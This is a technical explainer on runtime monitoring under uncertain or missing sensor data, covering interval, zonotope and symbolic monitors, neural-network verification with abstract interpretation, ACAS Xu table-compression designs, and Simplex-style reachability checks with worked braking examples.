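Many monitors compute something from a series of measurements, such as an average or the longest running time of a function. In stream runtime verification, an engineer writes equations that turn streams of input events into streams of results. Convent, Hungerecker and colleagues (2018) designed *TeSSLa*, a language for writing these equations. Every event in TeSSLa has its own timestamp, so events can arrive at different rates on different streams. *Runtime Verification For Timed Event Streams With Partial Information* (Leucker, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) uses abstract interpretation to extend TeSSLa to imprecise and interrupted streams.

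Their abstract streams distinguish two kinds of missing information. If an event certainly happened but its value is unknown, it carries the abstract value ⊤, which stands for any value. If the monitor received nothing for a while, the stream has a gap, which stands for any number of events with any values. One of their examples adds up all values since the last reset. With some numbers filled in, it works like this:

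| Input | Sum |
|---|---|
| 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 |
| gap | gap |
| 3 | ⊤ |
| reset | 0 |
| 5 | 5 |

A monitor that ignored the gap would report a sum of 9 after the value 3, which may be wrong. The abstract monitor reports that the sum has changed to an unknown value. After the reset, the sum no longer depends on the earlier values, so the results are exact again. A total that never resets would stay unknown after one gap, so quantities that depend only on recent data are a better choice when interruptions are expected.

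Leucker and colleagues gave each TeSSLa operator an abstract counterpart and proved it sound. An engineer can therefore write an ordinary specification and replace the operators one by one. A verdict of "true" or "false" from the abstract version then holds for every way of filling the gaps, and ⊤ means "unknown". Each abstract operator is as precise as possible, but a chain of them can still lose precision, as in static analysis.

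The guarantee holds only if the monitor has a correct range for each imprecise value and can identify when each gap begins and ends. If a network drops messages silently, the monitor will treat an interrupted stream as complete. Numbering the messages is a simple way to detect the loss.

### Why intervals lose precision

If x lies in [1.9, 2.1], interval arithmetic gives

x − x = [1.9 − 2.1, 2.1 − 1.9] = [−0.2, 0.2].

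The true answer is 0, but the intervals do not record that both operands are the same value.

Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, show how this affects a monitor. Their example monitor checks that the sum of a processor's last three loads does not exceed 15. At each step, it adds the new load to the previous sum and subtracts the load from three steps earlier. Suppose the first load is missing and the monitor has only a range of 1 to 5 for it. In the last column of the table, u stands for the missing load.

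| True load | True sum | Sum in intervals | Sum with a symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (missing) | 3 | [1, 5] | u |
| 4 | 7 | [5, 9] | u + 4 |
| 5 | 12 | [10, 14] | u + 9 |
| 7 | 16 | [12, 20] | u + 9 + 7 − u = 16 |

The fourth sum breaks the rule, but the interval [12, 20] gives only "unknown". The interval has doubled in width from 4 to 8, even though the missing load has just left the window and the uncertainty should have vanished with it. The interval will never become narrower, however many good readings follow.

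In this case, the monitor can simply store the last three loads and add them afresh at every step. Intervals then also give 4 + 5 + 7 = 16. Rewriting the calculation so that each uncertain value appears only once is worth trying before changing the method.

A zonotope would also work. It represents the missing load as 3 + 2ε, with ε between −1 and 1. The third sum is then 12 + 2ε, and the fourth is 12 + 2ε + 7 − (3 + 2ε) = 16. Kallwies and colleagues present their method as more precise than abstract domains in general, but they compared it only with intervals.

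### Symbolic monitoring

Symbolic monitoring keeps the unknown values as named variables, as in the last column. At every step, the monitor adds constraints from the specification's equations, the new readings and any assumptions about the system. For example, a reading of 7 with an error of 1 becomes 6 ≤ x ≤ 8. The monitor then passes the constraints to an SMT solver, which checks whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all hold at once. The verdict is "satisfied" if no solution breaks the rule, "violated" if every solution breaks it, and "unknown" if only some do.

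Assumptions can settle cases when the readings alone are inconclusive. In the earlier example with a temperature limit of 50, suppose the temperature can rise by at most 0.5 degrees between readings. The previous reading was 48, so the true value was at most 49 and can now be at most 49.5. The current reading of 49.5 allows values up to 50.5, but the assumption excludes those above 49.5, so the verdict changes from "unknown" to "satisfied". A programmer could code this deduction by hand for intervals, but a solver is more reliable when there are many streams and assumptions.

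A false assumption can cause a monitor to accept when it should raise an alarm. If the previous reading had been 40, the temperature could now be at most 41.5, but the current reading implies that it is at least 48.5. No value satisfies both constraints, so either the sensor is faulty or the assumption is wrong. A monitor that only checked whether a violation is possible would find none and accept. It should first check that the constraints have a solution, and raise an alarm if they do not.

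### Memory

Every missing value adds a variable, so a naive symbolic monitor needs more and more memory. Kallwies and colleagues therefore simplify the constraints at each step, which they call pruning. In one of their examples, user A may cause at most half of the total load on a processor. Three readings a, b and c are missing, each between 0 and 10. The total load is 24 + a + b + c, of which user A caused 1 + b + c. Half the total exceeds user A's share by

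11 + a/2 − (b + c)/2,

which is at least 1, so the rule holds. (Separate intervals put user A's share in [1, 21] and half the total in [12, 27], which leaves the verdict unknown.) Since b and c appear only as a sum, the monitor can replace them with one variable m between 0 and 20, and it can add later missing loads of user A to the same variable.

Pruning can provably keep memory constant without losing precision when all values are Boolean or when all constraints are linear equations between real numbers. For m numerical streams, m variables are always enough. In the Boolean case, the memory limit does not depend on the length of the trace, but it can grow exponentially with the number of streams.

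When a specification combines numbers with comparisons, no method of pruning the constraints can be both exact and limited to constant memory. Suppose two streams depend on the same unknown inputs between 0 and 1. The first adds each input to its old value, and the second doubles its old value before adding the input. After n missing inputs, the possible pairs of values form a polygon with 2n edges, and an exact description has to store all of them. Any monitor that compares an uncertain number with a limit has a specification of this kind. Kallwies and colleagues offer a sound approximation that needs only constant memory, but it can return "unknown" where the full constraints would have given an answer.

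### What the experiments found

Kallwies and colleagues tested a prototype on two kinds of recorded data. The first came from two real test drives, one of which exceeded the limit for nitrogen oxides. The specification had about 50 equations and determined, among other things, whether the drive was a valid test. The researchers altered between 1 and 20 per cent of the events by up to 20 per cent of their value. With 20 per cent of the events altered by up to 7 per cent, the monitor still reached the correct verdict on both drives.

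For this specification, intervals gave the same final verdicts as the symbolic monitor as long as every value had a range. When values were missing altogether, neither method could reach a verdict from the readings alone. But the symbolic monitor could use the assumption that quantities such as speed and altitude change little between readings, and it then gave the correct verdict with up to 4 per cent of the inputs missing.

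The second test was to detect heartbeats in an electrocardiogram with 2,700 samples and 14 beats. The specification compared each smoothed value with the 50 before it and the 50 after it.

| Disturbance | Intervals | Symbolic monitor |
|---|---|---|
| values wrong by up to 20 per cent | got worse over time, even with 5 per cent of the values affected | all beats correct with 20 per cent of the values affected |
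| several bursts of missing values | never recovered after the first burst | uncertain around each burst, then recovered |

An assumption helped here too. When the researchers gave the monitor a minimum spacing of 160 samples between beats, it detected a beat immediately after a burst. Filtering out detections that were too close together did not have this effect, because a filter on the output adds no information about the missing inputs.

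The prototype took an average of 25 milliseconds per event on the driving data, which is fast enough for a sensor that reports once a second. On the electrocardiogram it took 97 milliseconds per event, which is far too slow for live use. The paper equates 160 samples with about half a second, so a new sample arrives roughly every 3 milliseconds, and the prototype would have needed more than four minutes to process about eight seconds of heartbeat. The paper attributes the delay partly to the large window and partly to a simple way of using the solver, so a better implementation might be much faster.

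### Properties that compare several runs

Sometimes the missing information concerns an execution that never happened. An information-flow policy might require that a public output does not depend on a secret. One run cannot show this, because the policy is about what the output would have been with a different secret. Consider this program:

```
out = 0
if secret > 0:
    out = 1
```

A common kind of monitor marks secret data and everything computed from it, but it can miss leaks through branches that the program does not take. Suppose a program sets `out` to 0, then assigns it a nonzero value only if the secret is positive. If the secret is −5, the program skips the assignment and `out` keeps the unmarked value 0, yet anyone who knows the program and sees the 0 learns that the secret is not positive.

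Assaf and Naumann (2016), in *Calculational Design of Information Flow Monitors (extended version)*, use abstract interpretation to derive monitors for information flow policies. They call the actual execution the major run and the alternatives minor runs. A violation consists of two runs that disagree, so it is enough to compare the major run with each minor run separately. At an if-statement, the monitor follows the minor runs that take the same branch as the major run. It sends the others through the other branch and collects every state they could reach. At the end, all minor runs must agree with the major run on the public output.

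Computing these states exactly is impossible in general, so a practical monitor must over-approximate the branch not taken. In the program above, an interval analysis of that branch gives [1, 1] for out. The actual value is 0, so the monitor raises an alarm. If that branch also assigned 0 to out, the analysis would give [0, 0], and the monitor could accept the run. A cruder monitor that forbids every assignment to a public variable after a test on a secret would raise a false alarm in this second case.

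Such a monitor does more work than a stream monitor. The branch not taken may contain loops, so the monitor may need to apply widening while the system runs or use the results of an earlier analysis. Assaf and Naumann proved their monitors correct for a small language with integer variables and describe them as a proof of principle. The guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from how long the program takes or whether it stops. They acknowledge that such monitors have had little practical impact so far, partly because tracking the alternatives takes a lot of computation and false alarms are common.

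### Choosing a method

As in static analysis, intervals are the right place to start, provided that the monitor rounds them outward. The engineer should rewrite formulas so that each uncertain value appears once. The next step is to run the monitor on recorded data with added errors and gaps, as Kallwies and colleagues did, and count how often the verdict is "unknown". If the verdict is unknown only close to the limit, as it was for a reading of 49.5, a more elaborate method will not help much, because the uncertainty comes from the sensor.

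Relational domains are the next step if the uncertainty remains after good readings return, or if the same uncertain value enters a result several times. Zonotopes suit sums, differences and averages, since shared unknowns cancel without a solver. Each missing reading adds an unknown, so a long-running monitor has to merge old unknowns to limit its memory. Octagons are a reasonable choice if the useful facts are bounds on the difference between two values, such as a maximum change per step.

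Symbolic constraints are worth the extra computation when the verdict depends on assumptions that link many readings, or on a mix of logical conditions and arithmetic. They work best when there is plenty of time to solve them, as with recorded traces or slow sensors. A solver's running time is hard to bound in advance, so a live monitor needs a time limit. If the solver reaches that limit, the monitor falls back on intervals, and it reports "unknown" if they cannot decide the verdict either.

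## Applying program analysis to neural networks

A neural network is also a program, and an analyser can push a set of inputs through it much as Astrée pushes a set of values through C code. The network takes a list of numbers, such as sensor readings or the brightness of each pixel, and computes another list in a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (its bias) and usually applies a simple non-linear function. Training sets the weights and biases, which can number in the millions. The most common non-linear function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero.

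To prove a property of a network N, an engineer chooses a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs and tries to show that N(X) ⊆ Y. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes an analyser that does this by abstract interpretation. PyRAT encloses X in a box or a zonotope, applies a sound abstract version of each layer in turn, and checks whether the final set lies within Y. As in program analysis, the final set contains every output that the network can produce from X.

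### What changes from programs

A feedforward network passes data from each layer to the next without loops, so the analyser needs neither fixpoints nor widening and always finishes after one pass. The network also has no pointers and allocates no memory.

The difficulty is instead the width of the layers. Most program statements involve only two or three variables, which is why Astrée could restrict octagons to groups of about four variables. In a fully connected layer, every neuron depends on every neuron in the previous layer, so there are no such small groups.

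Non-linearity is the next problem, since a ReLU behaves like an if-test on the sign of its input. If the analyser can show that the input is always positive or always negative, the ReLU is linear over that range and the analysis loses no precision there. If both signs are possible, the neuron is unstable and the analyser has two cases to consider. With k unstable neurons, there can be 2ᵏ combinations of cases. Lemesle and colleagues note that computing N(X) exactly is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and every known exact algorithm can take exponential time.

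### The rules for one layer

Let x be the outputs of one layer, with lower bounds l and upper bounds u. The next layer first computes z = Wx + b, where W is the matrix of weights and b the list of biases. Split W into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The interval rule is then

lower bound of z = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
upper bound of z = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

because a negative weight turns the largest input into the smallest contribution. ReLU never decreases, so the analyser can apply it to the two ends:

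ReLU([l, u]) = [max(0, l), max(0, u)]

These rules give the tightest interval for each neuron if the inputs are independent. After the first layer they rarely are.

Linear bounds preserve some of the dependence. Instead of two numbers, the analyser stores two linear expressions for each neuron, one that never exceeds its value and one that is never below it. A weighted sum of such expressions is again linear, so an affine layer (the step from x to z) needs only substitution, with the upper expression wherever the weight is positive and the lower one wherever it is negative. For an unstable ReLU with input z in [l, u], where l < 0 < u, the upper bound is the straight line through (l, 0) and (u, u):

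ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

For the lower bound, the analyser can use either 0 or z, since ReLU(z) is at least as large as both. The better choice depends on the later layers.

### One small network worked three ways

Suppose x₁ and x₂ each lie in [0, 1] and a network computes

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

One of the two terms is always zero, so y is the distance between x₁ and x₂, and its true range is [0, 1].

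Interval analysis bounds each difference by [−1, 1]. Each ReLU output then lies in [0, 1], and their sum lies in [0, 2]. The analyser adds the largest value of each term, although the two terms can never both be large.

Splitting the input ranges tightens the bound. If x₁ lies in [0, 0.5], the first difference is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound. Cutting the range of x₁ into n equal pieces gives a bound of 1 + 1/n, which approaches the true maximum of 1 but never reaches it. Cutting both ranges once at 0.5 gives exactly 1, because y is at most 1 in each of the four quarters. Where to cut can therefore matter more than how many cuts to make.

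For the linear bounds, write z = x₁ − x₂, which lies in [−1, 1]. The rule above gives

ReLU(z) ≤ (z + 1)/2 and ReLU(−z) ≤ (1 − z)/2.

The two right-hand sides add up to 1, because z cancels. The analyser obtains the exact maximum in one pass without splitting anything.

| Method | Range for y | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | 1 |
| Intervals, x₁ cut at 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | 2 |
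| Intervals, both inputs cut at 0.5 | [0, 1] | 4 |
| Linear bounds | [0, 1] | 1 |

Linear bounds are not always this good. Suppose the network also computes w = x₁ + x₂ − y, which is twice the smaller input and so never negative. The linear bounds allow y = 1 everywhere, even at x₁ = x₂ = 0, so they give only w ≥ −1. Splitting on the sign of z instead of on an input proves w ≥ 0. If z ≥ 0, then y = x₁ − x₂, so w = 2x₂ ≥ 0. If z ≤ 0, then y = x₂ − x₁, so w = 2x₁ ≥ 0.

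Verifiers automate this as branch and bound. They compute bounds, split an input range or an unstable neuron if the result is inconclusive, and continue only with the pieces that remain undecided. The number of unstable neurons therefore affects running time at least as much as network size does. For example, the tool Relusplitter rewrites a network into an equivalent one with more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

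### What to prove without a specification

Astrée could take the properties it proves from the rules of C. A neural network that multiplies and adds finite numbers rarely has runtime errors worth ruling out, so someone has to specify what its outputs should be.

A network's required behavior can be specified when its inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, advises an aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports that it is clear of conflict. Its designers computed the advice in advance and stored it in a table. According to *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced an exact solver for ReLU networks, the table needs over 2 gigabytes, while 45 small networks trained to imitate it need less than 3 megabytes. One of the ten properties used to test the solver requires the network's score for "clear of conflict" to stay below a fixed limit when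 an intruder is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the drone.

Nobody can specify the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. Lemesle and colleagues point out that engineers use a network because they cannot define the right answer for every input. Engineers usually prove local robustness instead. Given an image x₀ and a small number ε, the network must assign the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the corresponding pixels in x₀ by at most ε.

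Local robustness is a weak property. It concerns one known image, whereas a camera in service delivers new ones. It also does not require the predicted class to be correct, so a network that classifies every image as a pedestrian is robust on all of them. A monitor could try to prove robustness for each new image as it arrives. A successful proof would guarantee that small disturbances cannot change the predicted class, but that class could still be wrong.

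### What verifiers can prove today

In 2018, Timon Gehr and colleagues at ETH Zurich presented AI², which propagated zonotopes through image classifiers. In 2019, Gagandeep Singh and colleagues, also at ETH Zurich, presented DeepPoly, which stores two linear bounds for each neuron, as in the example above. Most leading tools now combine such bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

These tools compete every year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, counted 8 teams and 25 benchmarks. A year later there were 13 tools and 30 benchmarks with 3,618 separate tasks, according to Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which had also won every year from 2021 to 2024, and PyRAT came third.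 The benchmarks vary enormously in size:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ten rules about advisories |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | 30 | rewordings of a sentence keep its class |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | local robustness |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | local robustness |
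| Image generator with a checking network | 0.5 to 68 million | 5 | the picture shows a vehicle at the requested distance |
| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | up to about 150,000 | robustness to changes in one pixel, several or all |

A network's parameter count alone is a poor measure of what a verification tool can do. The image generator is large, but only five of its input numbers vary, so splitting the inputs remains practical. The transformers are tiny by current standards, and their developers had to make them shallow and narrow so that verification might succeed.

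The share of competition tasks that a tool solves is hard to interpret as well. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out images that a simple method could verify. The transformer tasks also leave out images with counterexamples that a standard search could find. The remaining tasks test the tools well, but a tool's score on them does not show how many properties of an ordinary network it could decide.

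Better evidence comes from tests that Konstantin Kaulen ran during the preparation of a benchmark. He ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers, using 10,000 images per network and a time limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool decided about 95 per cent of the 60,000 tasks and ran out of time on 2,994. The table shows the results for four of the six networks as percentages of the test images. A change of 1/255 is one step on the usual brightness scale.

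| Images | Largest change per pixel | Network | Correct | Proved robust | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard width | 83.5 | 66.0 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4 | 60.3 | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard width | 57.2 | 35.5 | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard width | 41.2 | 27.8 | 2.4 |

The wide network in the second row classifies more images correctly than the network in the first row, but the verifier proves robustness for fewer images because it runs out of time more than twice as often. More computing power would not close the whole gap between the "correct" and "proved" columns. Even if every unfinished task in the first row ended in a proof, that network would still be correct but not robust on about 11 per cent of the images.

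Kaulen had trained these networks to make robustness easier to prove, which lowers accuracy (third row). Networks trained in the ordinary way would probably have far fewer proofs. In practice, a safety engineer can realistically expect proofs for small controllers with a handful of inputs. For image classifiers, proofs cover some images, at small disturbances, and each image can take up to 15 minutes of computation.

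### Checking the verifier

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) measures network verifiers against avionics practice, where engineers expect tools to be automatic and sound, including for floating-point rounding. Many network verifiers don't meet this standard. For example, PyRAT accounts for rounding only when it runs on a CPU, and users can turn this off to make it run faster.

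Until 2025 the competition's organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a small tolerance. In principle, one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require the input to satisfy the original limits exactly. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the organisers do not use the result against a tool that claims a proof. A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

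Two benchmarks exist mainly to catch wrong proofs. One contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss, and the other encodes logic puzzles with known answers. Even so, "verified" in a tool's output can mean different things. One entrant, SobolBox, may report a property as proved after sampling and optimisation, and its developer calls such results "high-confidence but unsound". Another, NNV, has a mode for large networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An engineer needs to know which method produced a result before relying on it as a proof.

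The second-placed tool in 2026 is called vibecheck because its developers created it with an AI coding assistant, Claude Code, in two months. Its ranking is good evidence that it works on the benchmarks, but a reviewer of a safety-critical system would want some other reason to trust its proofs, since the ranking doesn't show that anyone has examined every line of the code.

A verifier can support its answer with a proof that a separate, much simpler program can check. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but checking a claim that no counterexample exists requires a record of every case the verifier considered. That record can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Until recently, verifiers that produced such records could not use abstraction, the technique that makes large networks tractable.

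Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, propose a two-part proof that a neural network satisfies a property. The first part shows that a smaller, abstract network over-approximates the original. The second shows that the abstract network satisfies the property. Together they imply that the original does too.

The abstract network comes from merging neurons. Suppose two neurons have outputs in [0.9, 1.0] and [0.95, 1.05], and a neuron in the next layer multiplies them by 2 and −1. Their joint contribution lies in

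2 × [0.9, 1.0] − [0.95, 1.05] = [0.75, 1.05].

The method deletes both neurons and adds this interval to the next neuron's bias. This produces a smaller, abstract network whose output is a set that always contains the original network's output. If the verifier finds a counterexample that works only in the abstract network, the method restores some detail and tries again. The method attempts to write a proof only after the verifier has succeeded.

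The paper describes work in progress that has not yet been evaluated, so the expected savings in proof size remain a conjecture. A checked proof would protect only against errors in the verifier. Urban and Miné note that in avionics, a proof about source code does not count for the compiled program unless the compilation is certified as well. The same reasoning applies to a neural network, because deploying it requires converting a file of weights into code for a particular processor.

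### From an incomplete proof to a runtime rule

When a verifier cannot prove a property for all inputs, its partial results can still be used for runtime monitoring. An engineer can divide the input space into boxes, run the verifier on each, and store the boxes where the proof failed. At runtime, a monitor checks whether the current input lies in a stored box. If it does, a trusted component takes over. Otherwise, the system uses the network.

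The small network from above shows how this works. Suppose y must not exceed 0.8. The property is false for some inputs, such as x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so no verifier can prove it for the whole square. Cut each input into four equal parts, which gives 16 boxes. Intervals prove y ≤ 0.75 or better in 14 of them. The proof fails in two opposite corners, where one input is at least 0.75 and the other at most 0.25. The monitor therefore needs only this rule:

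```
if (x1 >= 0.75 and x2 <= 0.25) or (x2 >= 0.75 and x1 <= 0.25):
    use the trusted component
else:
    use the network
```

If this monitor accepts an input, y is guaranteed to be at most 0.8, and the check takes at most four comparisons. The monitor also raises false alarms. It rejects x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.2, for example, where y is only 0.6. In about two thirds of the area of the two rejected boxes, y does not exceed 0.8. Splitting each rejected box into four smaller ones would let the monitor accept one of the four, which reduces false alarms but takes more memory because there are more boxes to store.

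### The hybrid design for collision avoidance

Damour and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, applied this idea to ACAS Xu. The full table takes about 4 gigabytes, too much for most aircraft computers, so they replaced it with neural networks and kept only the parts that the networks could not reproduce reliably.

The boundaries of their boxes come from the grid of the original table. For each box, they computed the set of advisories that the table gives at its corners and the set that the network can give anywhere inside. The network passes if

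advisories of the network ⊆ advisories of the table.

In 87 per cent of the boxes, the table gives the same advisory at every corner, so a network that passes must give that advisory. In the other boxes, the network may give any advisory found at a corner.

Covering the complete input space would have taken about 36.8 billion boxes. Damour and colleagues needed only 304,000 because they considered only horizontal manoeuvres with no time left before the aircraft lose vertical separation, and fixed the speeds at 438 and 414 feet per second. The remaining inputs were the distance to the other aircraft, its direction and its heading.

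DeepPoly ran first on every box, which took about 15 minutes per network. Where it was inconclusive, two exact solvers, Reluplex and Planet, ran for another 48 to 63 hours. DeepPoly succeeded quickly where one advisory scored much better than the rest, mostly in uneventful situations. It was often inconclusive where the scores were close, which included many situations where the system orders a turn.

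The number of failed boxes depended strongly on the network. Damour and colleagues needed 974 kilobytes to store about 40,000 failed boxes for an earlier network, at 24 bytes per box. Their two new networks needed only about 4 kilobytes each, or roughly 170 boxes. Checking 170 boxes takes at most about 1,000 comparisons, and the system has one second for each decision.

These sizes are uncertain. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) summarises the same study but gives 162 and 39 kilobytes for the stored parts of the table. It also reports that the 2021 team did not disclose the implementation details needed to reproduce its results, so the discrepancy is hard to resolve. Even at 162 kilobytes, with 24 bytes per box, fewer than 7,000 boxes would have failed, and the network would still handle almost 98 per cent of all boxes.

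The restrictions on the inputs matter more. Damour and colleagues argue that the chosen speeds are the worst case most of the time, which is weaker than a proof for all speeds. A deployed monitor would have to use the full table for every input outside the analysed range, which would eliminate the memory savings. Analysing all 36.8 billion boxes at DeepPoly's rate of about 3 milliseconds each would take more than three years on one machine, before running any exact solver. Engineers could spread that work over many machines, but each additional input variable would multiply it.

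A network that agrees with the table also reproduces any errors in the table. Agreement does not show that a whole sequence of advisories keeps two aircraft apart, and *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) reports that the advisories from an early set of networks failed to do so.

### Simpler ways to match a table

Christensen and colleagues developed the idea further at the German Aerospace Center, using two open-source systems modelled on early ACAS X prototypes. They ran each network on every point of the original table's grid instead of using proofs over boxes. The grid has about 2.2 million points for the horizontal system and about 36 million for the vertical one. A small table stores the correct advisory for each point the network gets wrong. In the best designs, the networks had three to five hidden layers of 50 to 100 neurons and were right on at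 least 97 per cent of the points. The network and small table together were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones.

Exhaustive testing needs no verifier, and it covers every previous advisory and time to closest approach on the grid. But it gives no guarantee between grid points, where a network can be wrong even if it is right at the points on either side. The system therefore has to round each reading to a grid point before using the network. The box proofs of Damour and colleagues use abstract interpretation to cover every value between grid points as well.

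The network may be unnecessary. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel et al., 2026) converts the tables into smaller graphs that merge repeated parts and reproduce every entry exactly. If such a graph fits into the available memory and is fast enough, it is the better choice because it introduces no approximation errors for a monitor to catch.

All of these designs rely on a complete table of trusted answers and a small number of inputs. For a camera image with 3,072 values, splitting each value's range just once would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, and no table of trusted answers exists for the boxes that fail. The trusted component would have to do something cruder, such as brake or hand control to a person. The monitor would also need a different way to decide when to use that component, because it could not look up the image in a list of proven boxes.

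## Checking ahead of time whether the system can reach an unsafe state

A few numbers, such as speed and distance, describe how a car moves, even when a network steers it from camera images. If trustworthy sensors measure those numbers, a monitor can check where the network's command could take the car without analyzing how the network chose it. In online reachability, the monitor does this while the system runs. It starts from the measured state and computes a reachable set, which contains every state the system can be in within a short period. If the set includes an unsafe state, or one from which the fallback could not recover, the monitor raises an alarm and the fallback takes over.

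### The Simplex architecture

Most such systems follow the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A complex controller, possibly an unverified neural network, normally runs the system. A safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify, and a decision module chooses between the two. In the terms used so far, the decision module is the monitor and the safety controller is the fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which prevents aircraft from flying into the ground. Its fallback is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre.

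A state is admissible if it breaks no safety rule. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines a state as recoverable if every later state is admissible once the safety controller takes over. A car travelling at 20 m/s one metre from a wall is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one.

Let T be the time until the monitor can next intervene. The monitor accepts a command if

- no state reachable within T is unsafe, and
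- every state reachable at time T is recoverable.

If both conditions hold, the fallback will still work at time T, so the monitor can safely wait until then to check again. Repeating this argument at every check proves that the whole run is safe, provided the system starts in a recoverable state. The only assumption about the complex controller is that its commands stay within their physical limits.

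The fallback does not always need a proof in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes designs that compute the fallback's path at every step while the system runs. If the new path is not safe, the system follows the most recent safe path.

### A braking example

A car approaches a stationary wall. Its measured speed is 20 m/s with an error of at most 0.5 m/s. The current command applies for 0.2 seconds and can accelerate the car at up to 2 m/s². The fallback brakes at 5 m/s² or more.

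A higher speed, a higher acceleration and weaker braking all make the stopping distance longer, so the monitor only needs the worst value of each. The true speed is at most 20.5 m/s. While the command is in force, the car travels at most

20.5 × 0.2 + ½ × 2 × 0.2² = 4.14 m

and reaches at most 20.9 m/s. Braking from that speed takes at most

20.9² / (2 × 5) = 43.68 m.

The car therefore needs at most 47.82 m to stop. If the measured gap is 60 m with an error of 1 m, the true gap is at least 59 m and the monitor accepts. If the measured gap is 48 m, the true gap may be only 47 m, so the monitor raises an alarm. A monitor that ignored the measurement errors would compute a stopping distance of 45.66 m and accept the 48 m reading.

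This monitor assumes the worst possible command. The less information it has, the stricter it must be about what it accepts. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method that needs very little computation. The designer works out the recoverable region in advance and shrinks it by the furthest the state can move in one time step. The table shows this method applied to the car, with an assumed top speed of 40 m/s.

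| What the monitor uses for the next 0.2 s | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| The car's top speed and greatest acceleration | 51.68 m |
| The current speed and the greatest acceleration | 47.82 m |
| The current speed and the actual command, here to hold that speed | 46.13 m |

With the actual command, the monitor could accept the 48 m reading.

### Computing reachable sets in real time

A formula gives the car's stopping distance, but most systems have no such formula. One alternative is to simulate the fallback from every point of a grid and store the results. Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2014), in *Verified Switched Control System Design using Real-Time Hybrid Systems Reachability*, calculated that this would take 317 million years for a system with 11 variables and 100 grid values for each, at one microsecond per simulation. The results would also not show for certain what happens from states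 between grid points.

For linear systems, an optimiser can find a large ellipsoid inside the recoverable region. The monitor then evaluates one quadratic expression to check whether the state lies in the ellipsoid. But an ellipsoid often fits the region badly, especially when there are many variables. The largest circle inside a square covers 79 per cent of it, but the largest ball inside a ten-dimensional cube covers only 0.25 per cent.

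Bak and colleagues combined the ellipsoid with online reachability. Their monitor lets the system leave the ellipsoid if the reachable set shows that the fallback can bring the system back without breaking a rule on the way. The online calculation can stop once the set is back inside the ellipsoid, because the earlier proof covers everything after that.

Their algorithm encloses the possible states in a box and moves its faces outward or inward as time passes. The engineer provides a function that bounds how fast each variable can change anywhere in a given box. The algorithm then repeats four steps:

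1. Estimate how far each face could move during the next time step.
2. Build a thin box along each face to cover that movement.
3. Recompute the rates of change inside the thin boxes, and rebuild any box that proves too narrow or lies on the wrong side of its face.
4. Move all faces forward by the longest time for which none can leave its thin box.

A rebuild happens only if the estimated width doubles or the direction flips from inward to outward. Since the rates are finite, the width can double only a limited number of times. Each pass through the four steps also covers at least half the requested time step, so the total number of passes is limited. When the algorithm finishes the calculation, it halves the time step and starts again, repeating this until its time runs out.

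While the car brakes, a box method uses the speed at the start of each step as the upper bound on speed during that step. It multiplies this speed by the length of the step, which overstates the distance, but by less when the steps are shorter. Braking from 20.9 m/s takes 4.18 seconds, which the table divides into equal steps. The measured gap is 50 m, so the true gap is at least 49 m.

| Steps while braking | Computed stopping distance | Verdict |
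|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.19 m | alarm |
| 20 | 50.01 m | alarm |
| 40 | 48.91 m | accept |
| Exact formula | 47.82 m | accept |

Every row is a sound bound, so the monitor can stop refining as soon as one of them lets it accept.

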